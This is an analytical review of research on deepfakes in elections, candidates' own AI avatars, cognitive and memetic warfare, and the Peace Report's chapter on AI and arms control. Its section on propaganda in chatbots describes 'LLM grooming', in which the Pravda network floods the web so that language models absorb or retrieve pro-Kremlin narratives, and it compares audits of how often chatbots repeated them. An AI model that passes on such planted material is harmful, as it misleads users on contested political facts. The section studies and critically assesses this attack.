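Łabuz and Nehring overstate their evidence on the effect of warnings. They write that research has already proved that repeated warnings reduce trust, but neither of the two studies they cite isolates that effect. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment tested exposure to synthetic video, and Twomey and colleagues analysed tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine. In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, von Sikorski and Hameleers (2025) cite more relevant research showing that labelling content as disinformation or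 as a deepfake can also affect how far people trust news in general, or how credible they find accurate information.

Alarm can also distort the response to deepfakes. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and creators of such material and defenders against it in India. They found that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on defenders' expectations and on which countermeasures they prioritised. ISD's *Political Communication and Media Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) advises against wrongly labelling content as AI-made, because this exaggerates the abilities of people who spread disinformation.

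Other researchers think that even moderate concern goes too far. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation are overblown, partly because most people get their news from mainstream sources and would hardly notice better fakes elsewhere. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

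Łabuz and Nehring regard fears about deepfakes in elections as partly overblown, but point out that a fake can do some damage without deciding an election. De Nadal and Jančárik add that studies finding little consumption of misinformation often cover a narrow range of countries. Slovakia, where trust in news is extremely low, may not resemble them.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025) sees a greater danger than Łabuz and Nehring do, arguing in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that the harm to democracy is more serious than people usually suppose. Events in Hungary also raise doubts about the cautious view. Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, reported in April that governmental actors there had used deepfakes on a scale not previously seen in any EU country, whereas the 2023 survey had mostly found isolated cases. However, the Hungarian report concerns the volume of deepfakes, which does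 not prove that they changed votes.

"Pollution" describes the 2023 evidence better than "apocalypse", but it is not much easier to test. Łabuz and Nehring rely partly on opinion polls, including an American survey in which 74.7% of respondents were worried about how deepfakes would affect the coming election. A poll of this kind can't show whether that worry came from the fakes or from the warnings about them.

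### Later work on the same question

The 2023 survey ended by recommending that research turn from the technology to how people react to it. Łabuz and Nehring took this up in *Information Apocalypse or Overblown Fears* (2024), whose subtitle calls for the same shift. Gehringer and colleagues likewise consider cumulative psychological and social effects more worrying than any single fake. They say a deepfake whose emotional message stays with people may put them off a candidate, or off voting altogether, even if it is not especially convincing.

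They did not rule out direct attacks. In January 2024, a political consultant used a clone of Biden's voice in calls discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The calls may have reached 5,000 to 25,000 voters. In Bangladesh that month, a fake video released shortly before the vote showed a candidate announcing her withdrawal.

A report on the 2024 campaigns, which Łabuz wrote with Alisha Butala and Nehring for the think tank Future Shift Labs, focuses more on how campaigns benefit from AI. According to Bernama (2025), Malaysia's national news agency, it describes how generative AI has changed voter engagement through personalised messages, and warns that the same tools can contribute to disinformation and undermine trust. A press release, Bernama's *AI's Impact On Elections* (2025), emphasises the report's call for governments to regulate AI in elections.

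The German edition of Łabuz's 2026 book, "The End of Reality", has a much more dramatic title than the Polish original. Its subtitle refers to the beginning of "post-reality", while the Polish subtitle, as IFSH lists it, refers only to people in a synthetic world of deepfakes, ChatGPT and artificial intelligence. This difference is not good evidence that Łabuz has changed his position. As recently as 2025, he wrote in the title of a commentary that deepfakes endangered elections "apparently not in a direct way", and added "For now?".

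### Candidates who use deepfakes of themselves

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) analysed a database of incidents in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* and found that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive, even during elections. Some portray a candidate favourably, with the candidate's agreement. Łabuz has studied this kind of deepfake in three papers since 2025.

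The best-known example is AI Yoon, an avatar that the conservative candidate Yoon Suk-yeol used in his campaign for South Korea's 2022 presidential election. It looked almost identical to Yoon but used saltier language and jokes suited to internet memes. It attracted millions of views, and tens of thousands of people sent it questions, according to Inquirer's *Deepfake democracy*.

Critics objected more to what the technology concealed than to the technology itself. In The Korea Times' *Presidential candidates' computer-generated avatars heat up debate* (2021), Ko Sam-seog, a former member of the Korea Communications Commission, compared the election to a job interview. Ko argued that even a small company wants to see how an applicant speaks, but voters were getting something close to a fake. Ko also accused Yoon's party of using the avatar to hide habits such as a rude sitting posture and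 too many filler words.

Yoon's rival, Lee Jae-myung, soon had an avatar too. Screenshot's *In South Korea, AI deepfakes of politicians are being used to win* reports that Lee's party said his avatar was different from Yoon's because it used real footage of his comments. South Korea later banned deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, according to the Lowy Institute.

In *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, Łabuz and Strnad (2025) assess such advertising using a theory of deliberative democracy by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge and colleagues. In this theory, public debate serves to produce well-informed opinions (the epistemic function), maintain respect between citizens (the ethical function) and include people on equal terms (the democratic function). Łabuz and Strnad argue that deepfake advertising can damage the epistemic and ethical functions through manipulation,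 but may help the democratic one by reaching people whom language barriers exclude.

Deepfakes can help voters understand a politician's speeches. In India, Modi's team generated versions of his speeches in Indian languages other than Hindi. If the translation is faithful, listeners get the same argument in a language they understand, although they may think that Modi speaks it. AI Yoon changed the candidate's manner and words, so voters learned less about the person who would hold office.

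*Deep Fakes as a Tool of Political Advertising* (2025), which Łabuz wrote with Sławomir Soczyński, examines the problem using the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. A campaign might similarly edit out a candidate's hesitations, then make the face younger, add a foreign language and finally let software answer voters' questions. Each change may look minor, but together they leave very little of the candidate.

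The puzzle shows why a rule that looks at each edit separately could fail, but it does not settle where lawmakers should draw the line. Counting replaced features would not be enough, since a new voice may matter less than one invented promise. A legal test would also have to account for which changes affect what voters want to know about a candidate.

Pawelec and Łabuz reject the word "softfake", which some writers use for this kind of promotion. Their 2026 paper distinguishes seven uses:

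- addressing voters in several languages
- testimonials of support, including from dead people
- likeable depictions and flawless avatars of candidates
- AI-mediated conversations between politicians and citizens
- advertising tailored to individual voters
- campaigning under real or alleged repression
- illustrating campaign material

They argue that "soft" is misleading because these uses can still manipulate and deceive. Personal messages can fragment political debate, and some uses raise questions of human dignity. In Indonesia's 2024 campaign, for example, an avatar of the former president Suharto, who died in 2008 and so could not consent, asked for votes. Voters who may be misled have not consented either, even when the candidate has.

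Some of these uses are easier to defend than the term "deepfake" implies. While Imran Khan was in prison, his supporters in Pakistan campaigned with an AI version of his voice, which gave him a way to reach the public. His opponents then circulated fake recordings in which he told people not to vote. The campaign had already got voters used to hearing Khan through a synthetic voice, which may have made the fake recordings easier to believe.

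Pawelec and Łabuz also fear that a harmless-sounding name like "softfake" could make the public indifferent and hinder regulation. Łabuz and Nehring had earlier objected that the word "apocalypse" was too frightening. The two positions are compatible, but both assume that terminology substantially affects how people respond, which remains a hypothesis in the case of "softfake".

Pawelec and Łabuz expected generative AI to become the "new normal" in campaigning and recommended adapting the rules on political advertising, codes of conduct and media literacy.

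Most misuse of generative AI in 2024 did not come from campaigns, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, which warns that campaigns may not stay this restrained. Wider use would not necessarily mean more deception, because AI content also includes translated speeches and illustrations.

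## Information warfare and AI in security and defence policy

Hostile states can use the same synthetic media as election campaigns. In his work on security policy, Łabuz treats this as part of cognitive warfare, hostile activity that targets how people perceive, reason and decide. Much of that work is commentary or conceptual analysis, so most of the measurements come from other researchers.

### The fake surrender of President Zelensky

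Łabuz and ten other researchers wrote the arms chapter of the 2026 Peace Report (*Friedensgutachten*), an annual assessment by four German peace institutes. *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* ("Risks and Opportunities of New Technologies"), as the chapter is titled, explains how synthetic media become a security problem. Attackers can use AI to automate disinformation and tailor messages to particular groups. They reach these groups through social media, where deepfakes and other artificial content affect people's perception and judgement. The researchers say Russia uses such methods and see them spreading in the United States.

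In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24. They put a surrender message in its on-screen news ticker and a deepfake on its website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told soldiers to lay down their arms. The clip then spread on Telegram and other social networks. Some soldiers might have stopped fighting if they had believed it.

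The fake video of Zelensky surrendering failed for several reasons. The head did not fit the body, the body barely moved and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender, which meant many people expected one. Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own, and the large platforms removed the fake.

The defenders had a chance to act at each stage. Officials can warn the public before a fake appears, broadcasters can secure their systems, and platforms can slow its spread. An army can also require soldiers to confirm any surrender order through the chain of command, which would protect it even against a perfect fake. Labelling under the AI Act would not have helped, because the people behind such a video have no reason to label it.

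One crude fake shown to a public that had been warned is weak evidence of what a better one could do, especially if the real leader were cut off from the internet. Łabuz and Nehring also worry about people distrusting genuine recordings, and warnings may add to that distrust.

The way fakes are distributed has also changed since 2022. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), a report by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, says that adversaries now run AI-driven accounts that adopt personas, imitate human behaviour and join real conversations. A fake spread by thousands of such accounts is harder to stop than one posted on a single hacked website.

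The Peace Report group makes the much larger claim that people lose their shared understanding of truth once technology can produce convincing fakes. The group offers no measurement to support this claim, which is close to the "information apocalypse" that Łabuz and Nehring had criticised as hard to test. Eleven people signed the chapter, so the wording may not be Łabuz's.

### Cognitive and memetic warfare

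*Weaponising Minds* (2026), which Łabuz wrote with Bhairabi Kashyap Deka, treats AI, cyberattacks and information warfare as parts of "cognitive activities". The Peace Report group also sees cybersecurity and information operations merging into cognitive warfare. The Zelensky video is an example because the attackers needed both a hack and a deepfake.

Cognitive warfare has no agreed definition. Saccone, an analyst at the International Team for the Study of Security Verona, quotes one that NATO's Allied Command Transformation adopted in 2024. Under this definition, cognitive warfare combines cyber, information, psychological and social engineering capabilities for "influencing, protecting, or disrupting" how individuals and groups think, to gain an advantage over an adversary. It therefore includes protecting one's own population as well as attacking someone else's.

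Critics ask whether cognitive warfare is just psychological operations, the long-standing military practice of influencing an enemy's attitudes, with better tools. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, a commentary by a participant in NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare, maintains that the concept is broader. A naval officer quoted in IE University's *The Battle of the Mind* (2024) says it differs by focusing on the subconscious mind. That would be a real distinction, but hard to apply, because ordinary advertising also works partly below conscious thought.

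Memetic warfare is a narrower idea: the use of memes, which are pictures, jokes or phrases that people copy, alter and pass on, to influence a conflict. In *Politics by Other Memes*, Syvak sorts Ukrainian memes from after the 2022 invasion into those that celebrate Ukrainian heroism, mock Russians or show Ukrainians laughing at themselves. Syvak considers them effective but hard to control or predict. Ordinary internet users can take part too. IFHV's *Dr. Meis publishes on Memetic Warfare in Russo-Ukrainian Conflict* presents research by Mareike Meis and Eva Johais on NAFO, an online group that supports Ukraine with memes and has also played a part on the real battlefield.

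These examples come from the Ukrainian side. In a 2026 article on "cognitive security", or the protection of people's thinking from hostile manipulation, Łabuz and Katarzyna Mika-Łabuz examine memetic warfare as a threat. They consider legal approaches and non-legal safeguards in Poland.

Memes are hard to regulate by law. Many make no factual claim that a court could judge false, and most people who share them have no link to a foreign state. Since 2023, Poland's criminal code has punished people who spread disinformation for a foreign intelligence service in order to cause serious disruption. This provision could apply to an organiser, but not to someone who reposts a joke. The AI Act would not help much either, because a cartoon that nobody takes for a real recording is not a deepfake. Non-legal measures, such as teaching people to recognise manipulation, avoid these problems but take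 years to work.

The vagueness of "cognitive warfare" also raises a concern about free speech. If any message that changes people's attitudes can be an attack, a government can describe its domestic critics as part of an enemy operation. The *Raport Zespołu ds. Dezinformacji* (2025), by a Polish state commission on Russian and Belarusian influence, shows how wide the category can become. It describes a Russian "cognitive war" against Poland, and its case studies include disinformation about COVID-19 and vaccines. Russian outlets may well spread such material, but many Poles sincerely doubted the vaccines. ECFR's *The battle for the mind* calls for European institutions that can interpret threats, coordinate responses and act fast. Those institutions would have considerable power to decide which opinions count as hostile.

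Łabuz has taken a position in a related dispute. The subtitle of *The 'Reverse Brussels Effect'*, a 2025 commentary that IFSH lists, describes criticism of EU regulations as "weaponised against liberal values". Łabuz had also argued that a standard label on a deepfake does not violate freedom of speech. Both points have some merit, because a label leaves the content online and some critics of regulation do act in bad faith. But neither helps an authority distinguish cognitive warfare from political argument, and describing criticism as a weapon will do little to reassure people who fear that governments will treat it that way. Rules against fake accounts, hacked broadcasters or hidden foreign funding would be easier to defend, because an authority can enforce them without judging anyone's opinions.

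### Propaganda in chatbots

In the title of another 2026 commentary, Łabuz calls deepfakes "only the tip of the iceberg". The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) likewise sees a growing threat in the manipulation of generative models, after early worries centred on deepfakes. In *Mój chatbot Władimir* ("My Chatbot Vladimir", 2026), an article on this manipulation for the Polish technology site Spider's Web, Łabuz and Rafał Pikuła argue that the truth gets lost among worse information because it costs more to establish and describe, and that AI has made infecting the web extremely easy and effective.

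The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the sites publish about three million articles a year, nearly all copied from pro-government Russian blogs and media, and attract almost no real readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems. It named this technique "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. The conclusion is plausible, but it is inferred from the lack of readers.

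A planted page can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. In the first, an automated crawler copies the page into a large web archive, a developer uses the archive as training data, and the model learns the page's claims. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, audited one such archive, Common Crawl, for *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It found Pravda material there and further signs that models had absorbed it. However, finding a page in an archive does not show that it affected a model, because the archive is enormous and developers filter the data.

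The other way is through live search, when the chatbot finds the planted page on the web and bases its answer on it. This requires no retraining. Lawfare describes propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search engines. Planted pages probably work best on obscure questions that reliable media have not covered.

Tests of how often this works have produced very different figures:

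- NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked leading chatbots about the network's stories in early 2025. They repeated its narratives in 33% of answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).
- In an academic audit reported by UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, researchers put 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.
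- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in five languages. About 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*.

These percentages measure different things. NewsGuard and the academic audit counted repeated falsehoods, while ISD counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a Russian state outlet simply to report Moscow's position. NewsGuard asked about stories that the network was known to have spread, and some of ISD's questions were deliberately manipulative, so neither figure shows how often an ordinary user would meet propaganda. The academic audit was small and preliminary. In the UTS article's own test of two NewsGuard prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

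The problem persisted into 2026. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported new cases in July. In June, Tomasz Chłoń, the Polish foreign ministry's envoy for countering disinformation, warned in Polskie Radio's *Russian disinformation is poisoning AI tools, Polish official warns* (2026) that Russia was flooding the internet with propaganda to influence AI tools. But developers have since replaced the models tested in 2025, so the figures from those tests do not describe current chatbots.

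Łabuz and Pikuła are therefore right that flooding the web is cheap. It is "effective" only in the sense that some propaganda appears in some AI answers. None of the tests measured whether users believed what they read.

PISM recommends securing training datasets quickly, strengthening moderation and adapting EU and national rules. Clean training data would not stop a chatbot from finding a planted page through live search, so developers would also have to check the sources it retrieves. Outsiders can't easily help because, as Lawfare points out, a false claim in a private chat leaves no public post to flag.

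### The Peace Report on AI and arms control

Most of the Peace Report chapter is about weapons and arms control. The group's central concern is dual use, the use of the same technology for civilian and military purposes. A model that manages traffic or improves a factory can also help an army recognise targets or plan supplies. Export controls work best on identifiable products, but AI is mostly software that people can copy and often download freely. Governments would have to control abstract functions, which the group considers hardly feasible.

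**Military decisions.** According to the group, weapons have so far been autonomous mainly in less critical functions such as navigation, route planning and the coordination of drone swarms. AI also increasingly helps identify targets, for example by spotting camouflage nets and alerting an operator, but a human usually still decides whether to attack. Electronic jamming makes this human control harder to maintain, because a drone that loses its data link can't receive orders. Ukraine steers some drones through fibre-optic cables, which limits their range. The German manufacturer Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can engage targets without a continuous connection.

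The group attributes the limited use of fully autonomous weapons to the international debate since 2014. Armies may also hesitate because they do not trust the machines to pick the right target, and the group does not separate the two explanations. It doubts that the restraint will last. It cites a dispute between the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and the AI company Anthropic as a sign that ethical objections have limited influence on governments seeking power.

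The group considered a binding ban unrealistic in 2026. It said that vetoes by technologically leading states and disputes over definitions had blocked progress in the UN talks, and that the draft text under negotiation contained no ban. It placed more hope in shared standards, such as a 2024 plan on human control and reliability that 61 states supported, and in building legal and ethical requirements into systems from the start.

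**Cyberattacks.** AI helps people without deep expertise write malicious software and automate phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or data. The group believes this makes it considerably easier to gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Attackers can take the AI models that companies use to automate work or detect errors and use them with almost no changes.

A 2026 article by Lena-Sophie Drews and Łabuz compares how Germany, France and Poland organise their cybersecurity. It is about the structure of institutions rather than AI, but AI is relevant because automated attacks can leave agencies less time to work out which of them is responsible.

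The group wants civilian universities to do more security and defence research, but many lack protection against espionage, theft and misuse. It recommends stronger research security, including ethics and security committees. It opposes both bans on military research and any duty to work with the German armed forces, partly because civilian and military research are often impossible to distinguish. Biology is especially difficult because AI tools that design proteins speed up vaccine development but can also make it easier to alter dangerous agents. These tools also have fewer safeguards than language models. The chapter discusses expert proposals to control training data and access, and to watermark engineered genetic sequences.

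AI can also help inspectors check whether states keep their arms control promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, and satellites can photograph almost any place on Earth every few hours. People can't examine all of this efficiently without software. But a state accused of cheating must be able to trust the analysis, and methods for explaining how an AI system reached its conclusion exist in only a few areas. The group proposes that Germany hold a workshop to begin an international process on the subject. Inspectors would also have to guard against falsified satellite images. Łabuz warned about these in 2023, but the chapter's discussion of verification doesn't mention them.

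**Skills and digital sovereignty.** The group recommends that Germany and Europe build up key AI skills and depend less on the United States and China. This requires research capacity, computing power, critical raw materials and resilient supply chains. The group fears that even important European companies, such as the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, could be caught between the two powers. The chapter does not estimate what greater independence would cost.

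None of the chapter's eight recommendations deals with disinformation or deepfakes, although the group presents cognitive warfare as a serious threat. More European computing power would not by itself stop fake videos or planted web pages.
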